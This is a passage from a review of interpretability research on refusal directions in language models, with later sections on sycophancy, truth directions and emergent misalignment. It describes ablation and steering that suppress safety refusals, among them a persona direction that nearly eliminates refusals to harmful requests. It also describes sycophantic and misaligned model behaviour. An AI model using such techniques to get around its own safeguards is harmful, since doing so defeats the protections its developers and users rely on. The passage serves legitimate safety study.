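The main experiment used OLMo 3 7B and 42 pairs of similar requests, 23 from an original run and 19 from a replication. In a typical pair, one request asks for help with embezzling an employer's money and the other for help with managing it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request into the model's processing of the other. This shifted the model's projections on two directions, one for refusal and one for moral judgment. The next step was to copy only the part of the activation that lay in a subspace of moral content, and to increase the subspace's dimension k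 from 1 to 16. The transfer is the share of the full effect that this partial copy reproduces:

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of copying } k \text{ moral dimensions}}{\text{effect of copying everything}}$$

| Moral dimensions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer for moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Transfer for refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Copying random directions had almost no effect. Copying more dimensions of the moral subspace kept increasing the effect on moral judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped increasing after three dimensions. Copying a single harm direction gave a transfer of 0.33 for refusal, at least as much as copying all 16 moral dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo 3 depends on harm and only slightly on other moral content.

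The evidence that refusal and judgment differ is weaker than it looks in the table. Reblitz-Richardson didn't compute a confidence interval for the gap at each number of dimensions. A related summary of the difference was estimated at 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson relies instead on the levelling-off of refusal, which appeared in both sets of pairs. With 16 dimensions, the interval for refusal was 0.13 to 0.41, which excludes judgment's 0.66, but this comparison ignores the uncertainty in the judgment figure.

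"Refusal depends on harm" is also only a partial description. The harm direction reproduced a third of the effect on refusal, and about three quarters of the effect lay outside the 16 moral dimensions. The part that the harm direction did not reproduce could come from topic, wording, or aspects of harm that a single direction misses. The experiment also measured projections rather than actual refusals, which are uncommon in OLMo 3. The model refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a graded set.

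In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal seems to depend on moral content much more broadly. The moral subspace gave a transfer of 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgment, while the harm direction alone gave 0.59 for refusal. Ablation also suggests that refusal and moral judgment overlap. Removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. In OLMo 3, the same kind of ablation changed moral judgments by only two percentage points.

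Qwen2.5 7B falls in between. With 19 pairs, the transfer for refusal was 0.54 from the moral subspace and 0.38 from the harm direction. The gap between refusal and judgment was 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25. Because that interval includes zero, the data can't show whether refusal uses the moral content as broadly as judgment does.

The Llama comparison used layer 12, which Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges was partly a matter of choice. The choice of layer matters, as a separate experiment with 36 pairs of requests shows. At layer 16, copying in harmful content raised the refusal projection by 0.142 (interval 0.086 to 0.212), but copying in harmless content barely lowered it (−0.014, interval −0.084 to 0.052). In earlier layers, removing harmful content consistently lowered the projection. Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that Llama's decision to refuse is already fixed by layer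 16. If so, the decision can persist after the harm signal that produced it is removed, which would be hard to explain if the two were the same internal state.

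## Is the style of a refusal separate from the decision to refuse?

A model that declines a request may call it harmful or point out that it is only an AI. If a separate internal state controls this choice, response style is another component of refusal, alongside harm recognition and the refusal decision. In several experiments, steering changed the wording while the model kept refusing. But the wording of a refusal usually gives a reason, so steering may have changed the wording by changing how the model interpreted the request.

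### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 11 categories of refusal. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests beyond the model's abilities, including "humanizing" questions that treat the model as a person with a body or a past. Another two cover questions that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and the last is over-refusal. For each category, they subtracted the average activation over 32 harmless prompts from the average over 32 prompts that a model should decline, using Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

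Refusal directions differ between categories by more than sampling error would explain. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a category's direction in Gemma from different prompts, the new direction usually had a cosine of at least 0.95 with the original. Directions for different categories have a median cosine of 0.57, with a range from −0.06 to 0.92. The cosines average 0.71 among the seven categories that involve safety or over-refusal, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between the two groups.

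However, a cosine of about 0.5 is not evidence that two categories share a refusal component. Ten of the 11 directions are computed by subtracting an average over the same pool of harmless prompts. If all the averages were equally far apart, any two of these ten directions would form two sides of an equilateral triangle, with an angle of 60° and a cosine of 0.5, even if the categories had nothing in common.

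The over-refusal category may also be misnamed. The main text describes it as harmless requests that the model refuses, but according to an appendix, its refusal examples come from the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. That would explain why its direction is fairly close to those for crime (0.72) and hate speech (0.61).

Joad and colleagues also compared harmless prompts that Gemma refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The direction between these two groups had a cosine of about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction, which is computed from refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. Its cosine with the direction between refused and answered harmful prompts was only 0.28. If the same state carried the decision to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, the second cosine should be higher. However, refusals of harmless prompts may be unusually varied,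 as the variance counts for Llama suggested, and repeated estimates of this direction agreed less well (0.77).

### How the wording changes

Joad and colleagues asked steered models how to steal money from an old lady. The humanizing direction produced the reply "I am not capable of stealing money from an old lady". The direction for incomplete requests produced "I'm not sure what you mean", and the one for professional advice produced "I am not a lawyer, and I cannot provide legal advice". A general safety direction made the model call theft illegal and immoral.

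To measure this, they had a language model classify the reason given in 25 steered replies per direction. In Gemma, every reply under the humanizing and unsupported-request directions cited the model's own limits. Under the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of replies treated the prompt as unclear. Under the safety directions, 56 to 100% cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in the other models. In both Llama (48%) and Qwen (64%), the humanizing direction most often produced safety language.

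### Do all the directions act as one control?

Steering along the different directions generally made models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Joad and colleagues describe this as "a shared one-dimensional control knob". But their main results come from steering so strong that differences between directions are hard to see. In Gemma, for example, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts.

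An appendix gives results for weaker steering. The table shows the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts that Gemma refused when steered along five of the directions, with steering strength given as a fraction of the strength used in the main results.

| Direction | 10% strength | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Professional advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
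| Humanizing | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Unsupported | 89 / 22 | 91 / 38 | 95 / 69 | 99 / 96 |
| Incomplete | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

At 30% strength, over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82% across the directions, so the same strength doesn't have the same effect in every direction. The directions could still be stronger and weaker versions of one control. The humanizing direction at 60% strength and the crime direction at 30% both made Gemma refuse 66% of harmless prompts, and their refusal rates for harmful prompts were nearly the same (100% and 98%). But Gemma refused about 90% or more of harmful prompts at every strength, so those rates had little room to differ between directions.

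The refusal rates without steering are also uncertain. Joad and colleagues chose the test prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones, but the actual rates probably weren't 50%. In Llama, the measured rates were 44% for harmful prompts and 26% for harmless ones. If both rates had started at 50%, the weakest steering would have cut refusals of harmless prompts to between 20% and 29% while nearly doubling refusals of harmful ones, which no single refusal control could do.

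The weaker settings in Llama give a better test because their refusal rates stay far from 100%. At the strongest of these settings, the crime direction raised refusals of harmful prompts by 16 percentage points and over-refusal by 5. The direction for indeterminate questions raised the same rates by 5 and 8 points. This suggests the directions differ in which requests they affect, not just in how strongly they act. However, each rate comes from only 100 prompts, and the table may contain an error, because refusal rates of 44% and 26% imply an accuracy of 59% but the table lists 71%.

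So the single-control claim describes strong steering well, except for the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left both refusal rates at about half. The evidence is inconclusive on whether the claim also holds at lower strengths.

### Ablation and a mislabelled row

Ablation showed clearer differences between the directions. Joad and colleagues removed one category's direction and counted how many harmful prompts, across all categories, the model no longer refused. The table gives the results as percentages of the prompts each model had refused before.

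| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category, median of 11 | 6.5 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| One category, highest of 11 | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| "Mixed" direction in the main table | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| All categories in turn, average of five runs | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |

The main text says that the mixed direction draws prompts from all 11 categories in turn, but the appendix assigns those three percentages to other directions. The Qwen figure belongs to a direction from just one of the four benchmarks, and the other two are the best of five runs that selected prompts differently. Directions that took the categories in turn did much worse on average. The over-refusal row doesn't match either, since the main table gives 73.5% for Qwen and the appendix gives 91.8%.

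Directions computed from several categories of prompts transferred better than a typical single-category direction, but mixing categories may not be the reason. The direction computed from one benchmark suppressed 61 to 87% of refusals across the three models, while another direction from the same benchmark suppressed only 2 to 14%. The choice of prompts seems to matter more than the number of categories they cover.

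Even the directions that transferred well didn't affect all refusals equally. In Gemma, the one-benchmark direction suppressed 96% of refusals in the safety-related categories but only 25% in the others. This suggests that refusals due to missing information or ability depend partly on something other than this direction. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the direction behind safety refusals had little effect when the model refused because of an instruction in the prompt.

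### A shared core of latents

Joad and colleagues also used pretrained sparse autoencoders to look for what the categories share. They ranked latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Steering along the average direction of a category's top ten latents again raised both refusal and over-refusal, while steering with random latents had much weaker effects. Seven highly ranked latents recurred across the data sets. Others were specific to one kind of request, such as harassment or the transcription of audio.

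To estimate the size of this shared core, they compared each category's top 1,000 latents out of 16,384. They report that 878 to 893 latents, depending on the layer, appear in all 11 lists. These figures can't be right, because every pair of categories would have to share at least that many latents, and by their own counts some pair in each layer shares only 731 to 787.

Even the corrected overlap may be weak evidence about refusal. For a sparse autoencoder of the same kind and size, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports an average of about 91 active latents per activation. Joad and colleagues read activations at a marker token that is the same in every prompt, so many latents may never be active there and would tie at a score of zero. If fewer than 1,000 latents scored above zero, ties could fill the rest of every list with the same latents. Comparing the top ten or top 50 latents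 would be more informative.

Some latents in the core received different names in different data sets. A language model named latent 7137 after missing attachments in the combined data, malware and doxxing in the crime data, and translation of attached media in the unsupported requests. Joad and colleagues interpret this as one latent having several meanings, but the names could also differ because the naming model was given only the prompts from one data set that activated the latent most. If a latent responded to anything the model being studied was about to refuse, its name would describe whatever that data set contained.

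### Wording, topic and reason

The categories differ in more than refusal style, so Joad and colleagues checked whether topic could explain the directions. They sorted the prompts into 18 subject areas. The largest held 12% of the prompts, and politics and law appeared in every category. So no category was about a single topic, but the proportions of topics still differed between categories.

They also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite another kind of refusal, recomputed the direction, and steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, 26 replies cited such limits, compared with 6 without steering. Three rewrites towards safety raised the number of replies with safety language from 26 to between 30 and 33, a small change for 50 prompts. The other two rewrites had no clear effect. Topic alone therefore doesn't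 determine the wording, but the rewrites changed both the reason for refusing and the expected wording.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* controls topic more tightly. It uses 213 sets of four prompts, and the prompts in each set share a subject and sentence form. One asks about something the model can't know, another asks for something unsafe or private, and the other two are answerable versions of these. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were most similar. Each kind of refusal has its own control prompts, so the shared-pool problem doesn't arise.

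The difference between safety refusals and refusals due to missing knowledge became large only in the final layers. There, the difference favoured words such as "legal" and "privacy" for safety refusals and "presently" for missing knowledge. This fits the paper's view that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. But the data set kept only prompts that all six models refused or answered as intended, so it leaves out harmful requests that a model answers. The reason for a refusal and its wording also still vary together.

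*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* tested whether the wording of a refusal can change while the request and the decision stay fixed. It took the usual difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts and added it to Gemma 2 9B's activations while the model read questions about its own hidden instructions, which it already declined to answer. Safety phrases rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions of the same size. The model still refused more than 80% of the time. The test used only ten questions, and the list of safety phrases included general ones such as "I cannot provide".

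In the opposite test, a direction for questions about the model itself raised the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" in refusals of harmful requests from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. The paper describes the first effect as about ten times as large, but the increases are 7.8 and 2.5, a ratio of about three. Relative to its starting rate, the second effect is larger.

These results show that wording can change without the decision changing, but they don't show that style has its own direction. The direction that added safety language is the kind researchers normally use to control refusal. It may have made the model treat a question about its instructions as harmful, in which case that interpretation would explain the new wording.

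*Refusal Tokens* (2024) trained a model to begin each refusal with a token for its category, which let developers adjust the refusal rate for each category separately. A model without such training may not separate the categories.

### Response styles in questionnaires

Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires, because answers depend on people's response styles as well as on the content of the questions. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* defines one such style, acquiescence, as a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* explains that acquiescence makes positive correlations more positive and negative ones less negative.

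A questionnaire might have four items about sociability, two describing a sociable person, with loadings of 0.7 on the trait, and two describing a solitary one, with loadings of −0.7. If every item also has a loading of 0.4 on acquiescence, every correlation rises by 0.16. The correlation within each pair goes from 0.49 to 0.65, and the correlations between the pairs go from −0.49 to −0.33. A single factor that produced correlations of 0.65 within the pairs would also produce correlations of −0.65 between them, so an analyst needs two factors to explain items that measure one trait. The second is a method factor, which reflects how the questionnaire measures people rather than the trait itself.

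D'Urso, Tijmstra and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness Is Bliss*, found that when a questionnaire balances items that point in opposite directions, factor analysis often detects strong acquiescence (a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content) as an extra factor. Balancing the items also cancels the acquiescence bias in a person's total score. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* describes a personality questionnaire balanced this way. Its total scores needed no correction, but adding an acquiescence factor substantially improved the model of the individual items.

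Refusal experiments could use the same trick. In the reply inversion task, "Certainly" always meant that a request could cause harm and "No" that it couldn't, so a general tendency towards negative replies could look like a refusal direction. Researchers could also ask the reversed question, "Is this request safe?" A direction for harm should produce "Certainly" for the original question and "No" for the reversed one, while a direction for negative replies would produce "No" for both.

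### Crossing harm, decision and wording

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a more general way to separate traits from methods. An analyst measures several traits, each by several methods, and compares all the correlations. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate strongly, and much more than measurements of different traits, even those made by the same method.

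A version for refusal would use prompts from all eight combinations of harmful or harmless, refused or answered, and response wording that refers to safety or to the limits of an AI. Answers can have these styles too. For example, a recipe can come with a warning about knives or a reminder that the model can't taste food.

The wording of a refusal must be kept independent of how the model interprets the request, which is difficult. Otherwise, the harmless requests that the model refuses on safety grounds would mostly be ones it had mistaken for harmful. One solution is to fine-tune the model to choose its wording based on arbitrary cues in the prompt. Researchers could then compute the wording direction with one cue and test it with another.

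They would measure each variable in two ways. The internal measurements would be projections on a harm direction, a refusal direction and a wording direction. The external ones would be human ratings of harm, the share of repeated replies that refuse, and a count of safety phrases. Suppose each projection has a loading of 0.8 on its own variable and 0.4 on a method factor that affects all projections, such as prompt length. If each external measurement has a loading of 0.9 on its own variable and the eight groups are equal in size, separate components predict these correlations:

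| | Harm projection | Refusal projection | Wording projection | Harm rating | Refusal rate | Safety phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm projection | (0.80) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal projection | 0.16 | (0.80) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Wording projection | 0.16 | 0.16 | (0.80) | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |

The values in brackets are reliabilities, which Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* puts on the diagonal instead of correlations of 1. They measure how well a projection would agree with a repeat of the same measurement. The correlations of 0.16 come entirely from the shared method, but a researcher who looked only at projections might wrongly attribute these correlations to a general refusal factor.

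If one internal state controlled the decision to refuse and the wording of the refusal equally, the refusal and wording projections would correlate at 0.80, and each would correlate at 0.51 with both the refusal rate and the number of safety phrases. No published study appears to have tested this.

### A persona component

The persona a model adopts is another candidate. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a "compliant persona" direction in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. To find it, they compared activations under instructions to share information fully with activations under instructions to withhold it. They then added this direction while the models processed 313 harmful requests. The table shows how often the models refused.

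| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, then removed in the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then removed four layers later | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added in an earlier layer | 2.6% | 23.0% |
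| Persona added, refusal direction added in a later layer | 42.8% | 69.6% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model computes refusal first, and its persona then determines whether the model expresses it. The cosine between the persona and refusal directions was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the persona direction isn't just the refusal direction reversed.

The recovery to 96.8% in Llama is weaker evidence than it sounds. Removing the persona direction in the layer where they had just added it largely undoes the addition, so refusal should return. The later removals are more informative. Refusal mostly recovered when they removed the direction two layers later, but much less when they removed it four layers later, which suggests that the added persona has much of its effect between those two layers and after them.

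The direction may not represent a persona, either. The withholding instructions included "Refuse to share any substantive information", so the comparison is partly between answering and refusing on command. The small cosines don't rule this out, because instructed refusals appear to use a different direction from safety refusals.

The measurements also mix the decision to refuse with its wording. Zhong and Li counted a reply as a refusal if its opening contained phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry", so a refusal phrased differently would not count. In Llama with the persona added, 42% of replies counted as harmful and 56% as neither harmful nor refusals. Zhong and Li describe the second group as typically incoherent or off-topic, but it could also include refusals without the usual phrases.

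The harmfulness labels are doubtful too. With the refusal direction also added in an earlier layer, 96% of Llama's replies were labeled harmful, but a separate judge found almost no harmful information in them (0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3).

None of the 11 conditions removes the persona direction without also adding something to the model. The experiment therefore shows that an artificial persona can interfere with refusal, but not that ordinary refusals depend on a persona.

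## Do other safety behaviours divide into components?

The difficulty of separating harm, decision, style and persona could be specific to refusal or could come from the methods. Researchers have used similar methods on sycophancy, truthfulness, persona and misalignment, so we can compare refusal with them.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, a model repeats a user's false claim although it can give the right answer. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true claim. In sycophantic praise, it flatters the user, for example with "You are brilliant". The users in the prompts made claims about arithmetic or simple facts, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. Vennemeyer and colleagues varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise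 independently, then computed a difference-in-means direction for each labelled behaviour, so the labels determined both the number of components and their names.

In Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine 0.99) and nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07), then partly realigned from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. The table shows the effects of steering, averaged over layers. In each cell, the first number is the change in the targeted behaviour in percentage points, and the second is the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

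| Direction | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Each behaviour can therefore be changed with fairly little effect on the others. But this test doesn't show that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. The steering then increased sycophantic agreement and reduced genuine agreement. A single control for agreement would give the same results, because turning it up could only add agreement with false claims, and turning it down could only remove agreement with true ones.

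A harder test used questions about common misconceptions. Qwen3 30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies and with true claims (genuine agreement) in 6.2%. Steering along the genuine-agreement direction changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as any other behaviour. If one direction controlled both kinds of agreement, steering would probably have changed the more common kind more, so agreement seems to have at least two dimensions.

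But those dimensions may not be sycophantic and genuine agreement. Suppose the model has one coordinate for whether a reply agrees with the user and another for whether it is correct. Genuine agreement is then (1, 1), sycophantic agreement is (1, 0), and the two kinds of disagreement are (0, 1) and (0, 0). If the four groups are equally large and each direction compares one group with the other three, the directions are

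$$d_{\text{genuine}} = (1, 1) - \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13\right) = \left(\tfrac23, \tfrac23\right), \qquad d_{\text{sycophantic}} = (1, 0) - \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac23\right) = \left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac23\right)$$

The genuine and sycophantic agreement directions are perpendicular, but if early layers contain only the agreement coordinate, the two directions are identical there, as they nearly were in Qwen. The steering results also fit, because adding the sycophantic direction pushes towards agreement and away from correctness. When the user's claim is false, both pushes favour repeating it, and when the claim is true, they cancel out. Agreement and correctness span the same plane as genuine and sycophantic agreement, with the axes rotated by 45 degrees.

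Other papers divide sycophancy differently. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) proposes traits from HEXACO, a six-factor model of human personality, as its components, and predicts that some combinations would increase agreement and praise together. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), by several of the researchers who separated praise from agreement, argues that praise and subtler kinds of affirmation reflect one underlying tendency to flatter. This claim is about behaviour, so it doesn't contradict the finding of separate directions.

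### Truthfulness and the word "not"

Classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones often fail when the statements contain "not". In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this with a two-dimensional subspace, made up of a general truth direction and a second direction along which true and false statements swap sides when they are negated. They found it by computing one truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones. Their sum gives the general direction, and their difference gives the one that depends on negation.

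True and false statements swap sides along the second direction when they are negated. Negation also reverses whether a statement is true, so this direction tracks whether the statement would be true without "not". It could just reflect whether words like "Paris" and "France" belong together. In the invented activations below, the first coordinate is truth and the second is this match between the words.

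| Statement | True? | Words match? | Activation | Score on t_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | (1, 1.5) | 6.5 |
| Paris is in Germany | No | No | (−1, −1.5) | −6.5 |
| Paris is not in Germany | Yes | No | (1, −1.5) | −2.5 |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | (−1, 1.5) | 2.5 |

With only affirmative statements, truth and matching coincide, so the activations lie on one line and t_A = (2, 3) separates true from false perfectly. Adding negated statements reveals a second dimension, and the false negated statement then scores higher along t_A than the true one. The cosine between t_A and t_N = (2, −3) is −0.38.

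Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found almost this pattern in Qwen2.5 1.5B, with a cosine of −0.415. The affirmative direction scored 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, where 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. On affirmative statements alone, a second dimension didn't help. When the pairs of true and false statements included both affirmative and negated statements, the component with the most variance had a cosine of 0.96 with the negation-dependent direction and only 0.16 with the general one, so keeping only that component would have kept the confound and lost most of the general truth direction.

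A confound can also hide dimensions. Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop and read the activation there, so that the last token was always the same. Without the full stop, the last token was the word that made the sentence true or false, and truth looked one-dimensional because the direction was picking up the word itself. A classifier that used every coordinate beat the single direction by only 0.016 on average across six models, compared with 0.094 with the full stop.

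The count also changes with depth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that at layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, the negation-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction explained the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the model's processing. This fits the idea that the model first registers whether the words match and then applies the "not".

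More varied data give more directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth, such as empirical, logical and fictional. Classifiers trained on one kind worked well on the others. Ying and colleagues then used repeated erasure to extract five directions shared by all their data sets, nine shared by some, and four specific to each. These counts reflect the procedure more than the model, because they chose when to stop at each stage. Counts from repeated erasure also depend on the coordinates.

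The classifiers for the five kinds of truth mostly failed on sycophantic lying, with scores of about 0.55. This is some evidence against describing sycophantic agreement as agreement plus incorrectness, because a general correctness direction should detect a false answer given to please a user. But a classifier trained on all the data did well on everything, so a shared direction exists.

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) applied the search for refusal cones to truth and got yet another count. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements, and searched for directions that produce "Yes" for false statements when added and "No" for true ones when ablated. In Qwen2.5 7B, ablating directions from cones of every size up to five dimensions, the largest they tried, reversed 100% of the correct answers. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate was 100% for two dimensions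 but 54% for three and 27% for five. But a direction that favours the word "Yes" would also meet both conditions. Asking "Is this statement false?" would detect such a direction, but testing negated statements wouldn't.

### The components of persona space

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) had three models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions. The researchers averaged the activations over each role's replies and ran PCA on the averages. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variance. The researchers named the main components by hand, after looking at the roles at either end of each one.

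The first component runs from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the model's default assistant persona lies close to the consultant end. This component replicated well, with the roles' positions along it correlating at more than 0.92 between any two models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component seems to separate collectives such as a hive from individuals such as a teenager. Its correlation was 0.89 between those two models but below 0.61 between either of them and Gemma. The third component correlated at 0.56 between Qwen and Llama and at close to zero with Gemma, and Lu and colleagues put question marks after the names they gave it.

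The models may differ in their smaller components, or PCA may have chosen different axes for similar subspaces. A Procrustes rotation fitted on half of the roles and tested on the other half could show which is the case. The list of roles also affects the result. If every role were a profession, the gap between assistants and ghosts could not dominate the variance.

The "assistant axis" is the average default activation minus the average over roles. In the middle layer, its cosine with the first principal component was above 0.71 in all three models. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks that give the model a persona. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, keeping activations from falling below a typical value on this axis cut these replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

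### Do misaligned models share a direction?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that models misaligned by different data had similar misalignment directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the cosines between these directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Ablating one model's direction cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and ablating the same direction in two models trained on other data removed 90% and 78% of theirs. All the models were fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, so they started with a shared coordinate system.

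The agreement depends on the format of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared models fine-tuned on advice or ordinary chat with models fine-tuned on code.

| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
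| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Ablating the medical model's own direction in OLMo reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%. So separately misaligned models can share a direction but don't always. Rewriting the same medical advice as code lowered the cosine to 0.46, which suggests that some of the similarity between the advice-trained models comes from the format of their training data.

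Models can also appear to share a direction because the same data was used to measure it in each of them. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5 3B, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They computed each model's direction from the same 50 pairs of good and bad answers, all written by the medical model, and warn that the directions may reflect content or style. For each model, they ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, by how far each head pushed activations along the direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, compared with about 0.001 expected by chance.

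These heads also affect behaviour. Restoring each model's top five heads to their state before fine-tuning lowered the share of misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial one and from 42% to 11% in the sports one. The test used only nine prompts, but restoring random heads had a much smaller effect.

Nadaf looked for the source of emergent misalignment in a model that had not been misaligned. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5 14B the same replies under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and kept the top four directions of the resulting differences in each of four subject areas. These four persona subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more (0.80), so random subspaces are a weak comparison. The shared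 persona and style subspaces were mostly distinct, with an overlap of 0.18.

Removing the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace had no effect. Removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked more than misalignment.

Li and colleagues doubt that an evil persona explains emergent misalignment. Their fine-tuned models gave more misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the training data. The correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and misalignment averaged −0.75 across four models. When they instructed the original models to be evil instead, the correlation averaged −0.08. The models differed widely, though, and in OLMo the two correlations were nearly the same, at −0.65 and −0.66.

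### Is refusal typical?

Refusal looks fairly typical of safety behaviours. As with misalignment and the assistant persona, a difference in means strongly affects behaviour, and more varied prompts or a different search produce more directions. But in every case the researcher's choices greatly influenced the number of components.

| Behaviour | Components | What set the number | Where the names came from |
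|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, by category | 11 | Number of categories | Category labels |
| Refusal, cones | Up to 5 | How weak the worst direction may be | Not named separately |
| Sycophancy (Vennemeyer and colleagues) | 3 | Number of labelled behaviours | Behaviour labels |
| Truth and negation | 2 | Two labels, truth and negation | The same labels |
| Truth, cones (Yu and colleagues) | Up to 5 | Largest size tried | Not named separately |
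| Persona (Lu and colleagues) | 4 to 19 | 70% of the variance | Roles at each end |
| Misalignment | 1 per model | One comparison | Labels for good and bad answers |
| Reckless persona (Nadaf) | 4 per subject | Fixed by the researcher | Instructions to the model |

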